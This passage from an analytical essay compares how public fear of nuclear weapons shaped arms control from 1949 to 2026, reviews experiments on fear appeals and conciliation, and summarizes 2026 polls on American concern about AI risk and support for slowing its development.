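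When President Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test in September 1949, officials expected public hysteria. According to Graham, this expectation was a major reason they decided to enlarge the American stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. He may overstate the point, since the Soviet test was a strong reason in itself, but he is right that the hysteria never came. Public support for negotiations on international control rose above 60 percent after the announcement, then slipped back within eight months. The episode suggests that officials can make policy in response to a panic they expect, even if it never happens.

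### Sputnik and the missile gap

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 campaign. The United States was actually ahead. In September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The Kennedy administration built up its missile force anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

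This was fear of the adversary, and it made building more weapons look like the obvious remedy. Eisenhower resisted some of the pressure. He rejected the Gaither committee's proposal to spend $25 billion on shelters, and he responded to demands for a missile defense system by putting all the research under one new agency without deploying a system.

Eisenhower also offered to stop nuclear testing in August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, and the moratorium that followed lasted almost three years. The same period of high fear therefore produced both a missile buildup and a halt to tests. Knowing only that people were afraid would not have been enough to predict either, because fear of Soviet missiles contributed to the buildup and anger abroad over fallout contributed to the halt.

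### Why fear faded after 1963

In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans in 1959 listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, and the issue soon dropped off the list. He also reports that magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 turned up.

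Boyer argues that the test ban and later treaties calmed people by giving an appearance of progress while the arms race continued. Both superpowers built more destructive missiles, and the United States tested some bombs fifty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the tests were underground and people no longer saw mushroom clouds. Boyer also points to hopeful publicity about nuclear power, and to the growing complexity of nuclear strategy, which left even interested citizens feeling unqualified to discuss it.

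Part of the fall from 64 to 16 percent may reflect a difference in the questions people were asked. Boyer's footnote cites both a book on Americans' hopes and fears and a collection of Gallup polls, and one figure may come from each. The two readings are also six years apart, so they can't show when the decline happened. Smith's figures suggest that much of it came before the treaty, since the share of Americans expecting a world war fell by more than half between September 1961 and April 1963.

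The Vietnam War is another explanation. Graham calls the years from 1963 to the late 1970s the "quiet nuclear age" and finds that Vietnam, and later the economy, took up the public's attention. When pollsters ask for the single most important problem, someone who switches from nuclear war to another answer may feel no safer from nuclear war. Many people had stopped talking about the danger but still remembered it. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast in November 1965, they immediately assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

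Boyer's argument fits the organized movement better than the wider public. The movement lost its main cause when atmospheric testing stopped, but the public's fears had begun to ease earlier. He also concedes that the calm had "a certain rational basis," because relations with Moscow had improved and war had become less likely even as the arsenals grew.

### The agreements of 1968 and 1972

Public alarm had little to do with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Officials in Washington and Moscow worried about other countries getting the bomb, especially after China's first test in 1964, and the treaty placed its heaviest obligations on countries without nuclear weapons. The superpowers gave up very little, so they didn't need public pressure to sign. Boyer complains that the countries most likely to build bombs did not join, and by 1975 the treaty had 99 signatories, compared with 106 for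 the test ban.

The two agreements of 1972 restricted the superpowers more than earlier treaties had, though still not much. The ABM Treaty limited each to two anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. For five years, SALT I limited each side to the missile launchers it had already built or begun building. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, the area where the competition was then moving fastest. Boyer cites a researcher in Stockholm who noted that, despite all these treaties, neither side had scrapped a weapons system except to replace it with a newer one.

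A calm public did not prevent an arms buildup either. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would be a waste of money and bad strategy. President Lyndon Johnson overruled him in 1967, largely because he expected the Republicans to campaign on an "ABM gap." The administration announced a $5 billion system, officially to defend against China. Graham finds that Johnson judged public opinion correctly, since more people favored an ABM system than opposed one. But hardly anyone was eager for it. In 1964 only 6 percent of the public knew that the United States had no defense against missiles.

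The protests began when the Army announced where the system might go. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads, and several of the sites were near large cities. In 1968 and 1969 people protested in about half of the cities the Army had named, and scientists who had advised earlier administrations spoke out against the program. President Richard Nixon revised it in 1969 to put defending American missile bases ahead of defending cities. The Senate narrowly approved the revised program that August.

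The local protests over ABM suggest that the public was not apathetic. Boyer acknowledges that the ABM debate attracted considerable attention, but says it was confined mainly to strategists, a few columnists and a small group of arms control specialists. He relies mainly on Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, who saw "little public concern about the ABM issue." But Wiesner wrote that in 1967, before the protests started.

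National polls still support much of Boyer's picture. About 70 percent of Americans had heard of the ABM system by 1969, but only about 40 percent were interested enough to have an opinion, and no more than 8 percent knew any details. Letters to The New York Times ran two to one against the system, yet Graham found no national poll in which more people opposed it than supported it, except when the question emphasized the cost. He concludes that politicians and scholars mistook a small, active group for the public. The wider public may have felt some unease about living near the weapons. The share who said they would rather live in a defended city than an undefended one fell from 65 percent in 1964 to 49 percent in 1968, although the question had changed slightly.

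It is harder to say whether the protesters changed policy. Kaitlin Peach's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* lists the ABM protests among the cases in which the public influenced nuclear decisions. Graham attributes Nixon's decision to protect missile bases to conservative strategists who had wanted it for military reasons, but he also credits the activists with winning over another dozen senators. The system could barely get through the Senate, which made it a good one to trade away, so the protests may have made Nixon more willing to accept limits in 1972. Nixon's supporters could reply that the Soviets agreed to limits only because the Senate had approved money for the system.

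The public would have accepted either an American ABM system or an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit such systems. A majority always supported an agreement, even while more people favored building an American system than opposed it. In 1972, 59 percent favored limits and 39 percent favored a total ban. Americans had similarly supported both American nuclear tests and an agreement to stop testing.

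Mass fear therefore had little to do with the agreements of 1968 and 1972. The Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, which gave both sides a reason to accept a freeze, and tension between them had eased. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 renewed that tension and delayed the start of the SALT negotiations until November 1969.

### SALT II and the comprehensive test ban

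SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, with the limit later falling to 2,250. By then Americans were paying attention to nuclear weapons again, but mostly to Soviet ones. Graham finds that the public did not focus on the Soviet nuclear buildup until the late 1970s. Organized pressure came largely from people who considered arms control dangerous. The Committee on the Present Danger, a group that included many former officials, campaigned against the treaty by warning of Soviet superiority.

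President Carter gave up on ratifying SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Fear of the Soviet Union kept the treaty from a Senate vote, but both governments broadly observed its ceilings until 1986.

The Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban in October 1999, during a much calmer period. The Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999), a survey taken within a week of the vote, found that 47 percent of people thought the rejection was a bad thing and 26 percent thought it was a good thing. Republicans, whose party led the opposition to the treaty, split evenly at 37 percent each. But only 49 percent of people knew the rejection had happened, and 38 percent had heard at least something about the senators' reasons.

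Among people who had heard the senators' reasons, 49 percent disapproved of the vote and 35 percent approved, compared with 45 and 21 percent among those who had not. Those who had heard the reasons were more likely to have an opinion, and most of the additional opinions favored the Senate. More than half of Democrats and half of everyone else said it was very important to hear the presidential candidates' views on the treaty. As with testing in the 1950s, many people cared about the subject once a pollster raised it.

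A senator who voted against the treaty therefore risked little, because most of the people who disapproved were not paying attention and many in the senator's own party approved. The poll is not good evidence for Graham's claim that leaders rarely respond when fewer than half the public wants something, because it didn't measure how many people had wanted a test ban before the vote. Pew asked its questions afterward, when Republican senators had already taken a side, and asked about the Senate's decision instead of the treaty itself.

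### The end of New START

By the time New START expired in February 2026, Americans were worried about nuclear war again. In a YouGov survey of 1,148 adults from October 30 to November 2, 2025, 46 percent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 65 percent were concerned about experiencing one themselves. The share who were concerned had been 69 percent in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the worry had lasted for years.

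Americans feared both nuclear weapons and the countries that had them. Sixty-nine percent told YouGov that the weapons were making the world more dangerous. Eighty percent were concerned about Russia having them, 78 percent about China, and 49 percent about the United States. Americans also still distinguished between disarming alone and disarming together. Fifty-six percent thought countries should give up their nuclear weapons only if all of them did, and 12 percent thought they should do so regardless.

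The strongest evidence that people wanted to keep limits comes from a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters on January 8 and 9, 2026, four weeks before the treaty expired. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, 87 percent thought the United States should accept Russia's offer to observe the limits for at least another year, as did 85 percent of President Trump's voters. Ninety-one percent wanted a new agreement; 57 percent preferred deeper cuts and 34 percent preferred the existing limits.

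Trump had once spoken favorably of the Russian offer, but he turned it down. "If it expires, it expires," he said in an interview published on the first day of the poll and quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). He promised a better agreement and thought it should probably include "a couple of other players." Secretary of State Marco Rubio also insisted on including China.

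This poll is a fairer test of Graham's thresholds than the 1999 vote because it came before the decision. Graham expects support above 80 percent to overcome all opposition, but here it had no effect. Groups that favor arms control paid for the poll, and its wording may have inflated support. Even if the wording added 15 points, actual support would still be in the range where Graham expects a government to comply.

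Low salience probably explains part of the failure. Fifty-four percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favored a deal with Russia, but people readily say this about almost any popular policy, and 41 percent said it would make no difference. No rally like the one in New York in 1982 seems to have taken place in the treaty's last months. Peach notes that nuclear issues have been less salient since the Cold War, though awareness of the risks is growing.

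This time the obstacle was President Trump's decision about whether an agreement with Russia alone was worth having, rather than opposition in the Senate. He could have accepted the Russian offer without a Senate vote, since it only required both governments to keep to limits they were already observing.

The case against the offer was reasonable. Inspections under New START had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so another year of limits would have depended largely on trust. Most of the experts whose opinions Russia Matters collected valued the treaty less for its numerical limits than for the transparency and verification it provided, much of which had already gone. Most still favored keeping the limits for a year.

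Even while worried about nuclear war, Americans wanted both arms control agreements and a strong nuclear deterrent, according to a poll that Issues & Insights (2026) published four days after the treaty expired. Peach also cites recent research suggesting that people may become more supportive of nuclear weapons when they see more risk.

### Testing and talks in late 2026

In autumn 2025, Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests them. Later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or test flights of missiles.

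Washington has since accused both China and Russia of very small nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association said in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed either accusation. It expected substantial opposition from Congress and the public if Trump tried to resume American tests. Polls give some support to its prediction of public opposition. In the national surveys that Peach analyzed, mostly annual ones from 2006 to 2023, average support for a treaty banning all test explosions stayed between 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

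American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss the accusations. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits could help with the verification problem that prevented a comprehensive test ban in 1963.

At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, the United States, China and Russia committed to talk about nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this commitment useful but "woefully insufficient." The three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without concrete results on arms control. The five countries' joint statement of January 2022 went further than the Shenzhen commitment by naming a world without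 nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. In a small sign of movement, President Xi Jinping's statement before the summit did not repeat this condition, the Arms Control Association noted. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and called that "a hard thing" for him. As of early December, none of the three countries was negotiating limits with either of the others.

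### The periods side by side

| Period | Level of public fear | Main object of fear | Organized pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1946 | High among scientists, mixed among the public | The bomb, and losing its "secret" | Atomic scientists' campaign | Talks opened, but the Baruch Plan failed |
| 1949–1950 | Less than officials expected | The Soviet bomb | Little | Larger US stockpile and the hydrogen bomb |
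| 1957–1961 | High | Soviet missiles, and fallout | SANE and other test ban groups | Missile buildup, and a moratorium on testing |
| 1962–1963 | High in October 1962, lower by spring | Nuclear war, and fallout | Test ban groups, including women's groups | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1964–1972 | Low | Vietnam had replaced it as the main worry | Local protests against ABM sites | Non-Proliferation Treaty, ABM Treaty and SALT I |
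| 1977–1979 | Rising | Soviet strength | Mainly opponents of the treaty | SALT II signed and observed, but not ratified |
| 1980–1987 | High until about 1983, then lower | Nuclear war | Freeze campaign and European protests | INF Treaty |
| 1991–2010 | Low | No single object | Limited | START I and New START, but the Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban |
| 2022–2026 | High, but with low salience | Nuclear war, Russia and China | Mainly advocacy groups | New START expired without a replacement |

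The levels of fear are rough judgments, because pollsters asked different questions in different decades. For example, the 46 percent in YouGov's poll who expect a nuclear war within ten years can't be compared directly with the 24 percent who in 1963 expected a world war within five years. The table covers only Americans, except where it mentions European protests.

Governments reached agreements in both frightened and calm periods, and failed to reach them in both, so agreements do not simply follow fear. But nine periods are too few to rule out a real effect. Suppose there were eight, four frightened and four calm, and that four of the eight produced a treaty. If fear made no difference, there would be 70 equally likely ways to distribute the four treaties among the eight periods, and in 17 of them at least three treaties would fall in frightened periods. Even a result that looked like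 good evidence that fear helped would therefore occur by chance about 24 percent of the time.

That calculation gives the comparison too much weight because it treats each period as a separate trial, when the same treaties, weapons and sometimes officials carried over from one period to the next. The result also depends on where the periods begin and end. If the row for 1980 to 1987 were split at the end of 1983, one high-fear period with a treaty would become a high-fear period without a treaty and a calmer period with one.

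Fear might plausibly also work with a delay. The treaties of 1963 and 1987 both came after fear had peaked, and frightened voters or leaders may have started a process that took time to finish. But the delay would have been less than a year in the first case and about four years in the second. If the delay can vary by treaty, fear from the Cuban Missile Crisis could also explain SALT I, ten years later. Government records are better evidence than timing of whether fear still mattered when leaders made their decisions.

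These cases are few, but they are enough to show that public fear is neither necessary nor sufficient for arms control. Governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons in 1968 and 1972 without widespread public fear. In 1946 and 2026, they failed to reach an agreement even though people were alarmed about the bomb and large majorities favored one.

Arms control outcomes match relations between Washington and Moscow more closely than they match the level of public fear. The treaties of 1963, 1972, 1987 and 1991 all came when the two governments were getting along better, and the failures of 1946, 1979 and 2026 came when they were getting along worse or had already fallen out. Sears would have predicted this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge relations partly by whether the two governments sign treaties. It also does not explain why the Senate rejected a test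 ban in 1999, when Americans had much less reason to fear Moscow than in 1963.

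## Experiments on fear and support for agreements

Experiments can isolate the effect of fear better than the historical record can. Surveys taken shortly before and after a frightening event also help, though they are less conclusive.

### *The Day After*

Researchers had an unusual opportunity to study the effects of the 1983 film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, because ABC announced the broadcast date, November 20, well in advance. More than 80 million Americans watched. Antinuclear groups organized viewing parties to recruit members, while the publisher of the conservative magazine National Review predicted "an ignorant public hysteria."

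In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the film mainly made people think more about nuclear war. This happened whether or not they had watched it, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself. The effect faded after several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about food, shelter and their own chances of survival after an attack. Some reported more worry, especially those with less education, though the studies disagreed about which emotions had changed.

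More than a dozen studies, conducted minutes to months after the broadcast, found no change in opinions on policy questions such as arms control and defense spending. In one of these studies, *The Day After*, Cross and Saxe (1984) surveyed 435 randomly chosen residents of the Boston area. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired, and also found that the film had not transformed views of weapons or nuclear war.

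Some of the samples were too small to detect a modest shift. Miller and Quarles (1984), for example, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. With groups this small, opinion on an evenly divided yes-or-no question would have to move by about 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. But so many studies found no effect that a large one is very unlikely.

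Fiske gives several reasons for the lack of change. About 77 percent of Americans already favored a mutual freeze, so few people were left to persuade. The film did not discuss policy. And thinking about an issue tends to strengthen the feelings people already have about it. Television reporters followed two families who showed this. The family that favored a freeze thought the film would shake complacent people into action, while the family that favored deterrence called it propaganda.

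A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, found the same result. The film made people more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on policy. There is less evidence about dramas about the adversary. Before the 1987 series *Amerika*, in which Soviet occupation troops served under a United Nations flag, 49 percent of one sample thought the UN was doing a good job. Afterward, 50 percent of those re-interviewed thought so, according to EPPC (1987), a Washington policy institute.

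Crossen and colleagues found, surprisingly, that *The Day After* helped President Reagan, which they call a rally-round-the-flag effect. Fiske's review found no change in trust in the government's handling of war and peace, so the gain may have been brief or limited to Reagan himself. Secretary of State Shultz may also have contributed to it. He appeared on ABC right after the film and said that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them.

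The predicted hysteria did not occur, and telephone hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a random survey of parents the night after the broadcast, found that the film had not upset their children very much, although older children were more upset than younger ones.

### Fear and the belief that action helps

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterward. In the second survey, people had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war, but they were more likely to say they intended to do something about it, especially if they had watched the film. Few seem to have followed through. By Fiske's account, people called antinuclear groups mainly for information, and Congress did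 not receive a flood of letters.

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behavior by frightening people, helps explain this gap. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw such a message moved further than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something effective about the threat. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the common worry that frightened people stop listening.

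Most of these messages concerned health, where people can often reduce the danger themselves. Smokers can quit, but a voter who writes to a senator still depends on the senator, the president and a foreign government. The astronomer Carl Sagan faced this difficulty when he warned in Parade magazine, three weeks before *The Day After*, that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze crops. A box in the article, headed "Something You Can Do," suggested writing to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) points out how small this remedy was compared with the danger.

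Powell also averaged polls on whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. About 40 percent of respondents thought so in 1982, 39 percent in 1983 and 23 percent in 1991. The questions covered different lengths of time, so the small drop in 1983 means little, but nothing suggests that the film and Sagan's campaign together caused a lasting rise.

Whether people have given up hope may matter more than how often they worry. Powell describes a study of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 that separated "nuclear concern," or frequent worry about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair," the belief that annihilation is likely and humanity will probably not survive. The two were unrelated. Students with more concern were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while students with more despair were less interested and less inclined to take part. This was a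 survey rather than an experiment, so despair may not have caused the disengagement. Students who already felt alienated may have been more prone to despair.

Beliefs about what works also affect which remedy people choose. Fiske found that antinuclear activists thought citizens could prevent a nuclear war but nobody could survive one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought the opposite. Survivalists tended to consider war fairly likely, while studies disagreed about whether activists did. The 1961 shelter survey had similarly found that people planned shelters if they thought they could protect themselves, whether or not they expected a war.

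### Fear and anger

An attack or a broken promise can make people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions can have opposite effects. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested this soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with a representative sample of 973 Americans. They had some participants, chosen at random, focus on what made them afraid about the attacks, and others on what made them angry. Fear raised people's estimates of future risks and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. Angry participants were also more supportive than frightened ones of deporting foreigners without valid visas, and less supportive of improving relations with Muslim countries.

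Anger and anxiety also seem to affect trust differently. In experiments from 2005, Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer found that people trusted acquaintances such as coworkers less when they were angry about something unrelated, though the experiments didn't measure trust in leaders. Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian found in *Anxious Politics* that anxious people put more trust in whoever they thought could handle the threat, such as health experts during a disease outbreak. A frightened public might therefore be as ready to follow a general who opposes a treaty as a president who proposes one.

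These findings suggest that fear by itself makes people more cautious, and that calls for retaliation come more from anger. Americans who backed new American tests after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 had reasons to feel both afraid and angry. Pollsters did not measure the two emotions separately, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

### Peace offers from hawks and doves

Experiments on reconciliation can test the idea, familiar from theories of ratification, that hawks can make peace more easily than doves. Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran one in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Participants read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense. Mattes and Weeks randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether the president withdrew troops from the Arctic and canceled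 exercises there or changed nothing.

Compared with doing nothing, conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and 12 points for a hawkish one. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular, while the dove still lost support. Participants were more confident that a hawk's concession served the national interest, and conceding made a hawk look more moderate. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) reached the same general conclusion from a series of experiments.

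This supports the view that doves lose more public approval than hawks when they pursue arms control, but it probably exaggerates how much they would lose over a treaty. President Richards gave something up without getting a promise in return. In the nuclear polls, Americans usually opposed that kind of step and supported agreements that bound both sides.

The other government also has to respond, and doves have an advantage in getting it to do so. In two experiments in the spring of 2021, more than 4,500 Americans read about a Russian leader who closed military bases in the Arctic, then answered whether the United States should reduce its own bases there. The leader was randomly described as a hawk or a dove, and closed either one base or most of them. The United States started out stronger in the region in one experiment, and Russia did in the other.

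| Stronger side at the start | Russian offer | Support for reducing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closes one of seven bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Closes five of seven bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Closes one of nine bases | 18% | Less than 3 points |
| Russia | Closes seven of nine bases | 44% | 6 points |

Participants thought dovish Russian leaders were more sincere in every case, but this did little to raise support when Russia would still have been stronger. Support more than doubled when the Russian offer was large enough to put the United States ahead. Participants cared more about what Russia could still do than about who led it. Similarly, most supporters of the 1982 nuclear freeze would not accept a Soviet advantage.

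Together, the experiments on American and Russian leaders fit Goldfien's argument that an elected hawk and an unelected dove are well placed to make peace. But all the participants were American, so nobody has tested how Russians would judge an American hawk. The experiments also varied leaders' reputations and military strength, not fear. They show what makes people wary of concessions, but we can only infer how fear affects that wariness.

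### Warnings about AI

Some critics argue that warning people AI could destroy humanity distracts them from the harms it already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none.

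Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

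These results are good evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract individual readers from present harms. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they don't rule out distraction in institutions, because talk of catastrophe could still affect what regulators study or what funders pay for. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers some of the wider evidence and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown. The experiments also date from February to June 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so people may now find warnings of catastrophe more believable.

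It is less clear whether such warnings increase support for regulation or a treaty. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policy and a petition for responsible development, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, address policy a little more directly. They surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Afterward, the median estimate was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, and 96 percent agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority.

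People with little knowledge of the subject changed their estimates most, with 60 percent raising them and none lowering them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them. The event had no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are probably unusually open to its argument. People can also call something a global priority without committing to a particular agreement. In 1946, for example, most Americans liked the idea of international control of atomic energy until pollsters mentioned sharing the secret of the bomb.

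Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about more specific choices. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

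In the experiment, putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Government control and international rules each had only about a quarter as large an effect. Support for international rules was stronger among people who already favored international cooperation in general. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. But the experiment randomized the proposals, not people's fears, so it can't show that making someone more afraid would change their choice.

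Participants from the two leading AI powers did not share the preference for international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national regulation. These results don't necessarily mean that a treaty would lack support, because the experiment did not include an agreement that would bind both countries and let each check on the other. The nuclear polls suggest that Americans would respond differently to such an agreement.

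Talk of a race with China might reduce support for such an agreement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians in both countries use the idea of an AI arms race to resist regulation and keep international initiatives weak. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has said that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation." This shows how politicians use the argument, but not whether it persuades voters.

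Limited evidence suggests that people can fear AI and still support competing in it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries. Those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. Weapons that kill without human control were still the least popular use in every country. The survey did not randomly assign people to read about an AI race, so the effect of that message on support for cooperation is still an open question.

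### Time, rebuttals and officials

Most experiments measure opinions within minutes, but a treaty can take years. The surge of attention that followed *The Day After* lasted several weeks, while the INF Treaty was signed four years later. An adversary's behavior can also change during those years. In an experiment with 2,324 Americans about tensions in the South China Sea, people were less willing to de-escalate when China's cooperation was inconsistent or declined over time.

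Experiments also tend to leave out opposing arguments. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read only one kind of headline, but in a debate over a real treaty, people would hear warnings about cheating and falling behind as well as warnings about catastrophe. The opposing arguments might cancel the effect of a frightening message, or reverse it if they make people more afraid of the adversary than of the technology.

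Officials may not react as the public does. In the 2021 experiments, people who resembled political elites in education, income and interest in politics mostly answered like everyone else. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety. Neither group had officials' access to secret intelligence or their responsibility for governing.

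Reagan had both. He wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed" and determined to prevent a nuclear war. He hoped to do so through deterrence and missile defense, and he went ahead with the deployment in Europe.

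## Public alarm about AI and the policy that followed it

Most Americans now worry that AI could endanger humanity, and most want companies to develop it more slowly. AI researchers and executives issued a series of public warnings in September 2026. Companies and governments have since announced several measures, but few limit how quickly the most capable models improve.

### How worried Americans are

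Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

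A Politico poll used stronger wording. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, and 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent called it almost certain. Sixty percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 70 percent of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. The partisan gap was wider in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious," according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

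More voters worried about AI's threat to jobs than about its threat to humanity. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 84 percent of registered voters thought AI threatened American workers, and 62 percent feared that it could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

Much of this worry predates the September warnings. In March, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53 percent when Quinnipiac repeated the question in September. Fear for human survival may have grown more. In 2023, 43 percent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction (cited in Roussel, Lauwaert and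 colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). But that question came from a different pollster, and more people may worry about a "threat" to survival than about extinction.

In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 64 percent also thought AI was moving too quickly, and only 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was moving too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

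Support for a complete halt depends heavily on which other options pollsters offer. The earliest poll in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

| Date | Poll | Choices | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds support it |
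| September 13–15, 2026 | Politico | Pause because AI is "good enough," or continue because of the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Released September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Many people who accept a pause when it is the only remedy offered seem to prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. The polls are up to a year apart, so some opinions may also have changed, but a third September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician who wants to follow public opinion therefore has good evidence that people want more caution, but much weaker evidence that they want a moratorium.

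### How much voters thought about it

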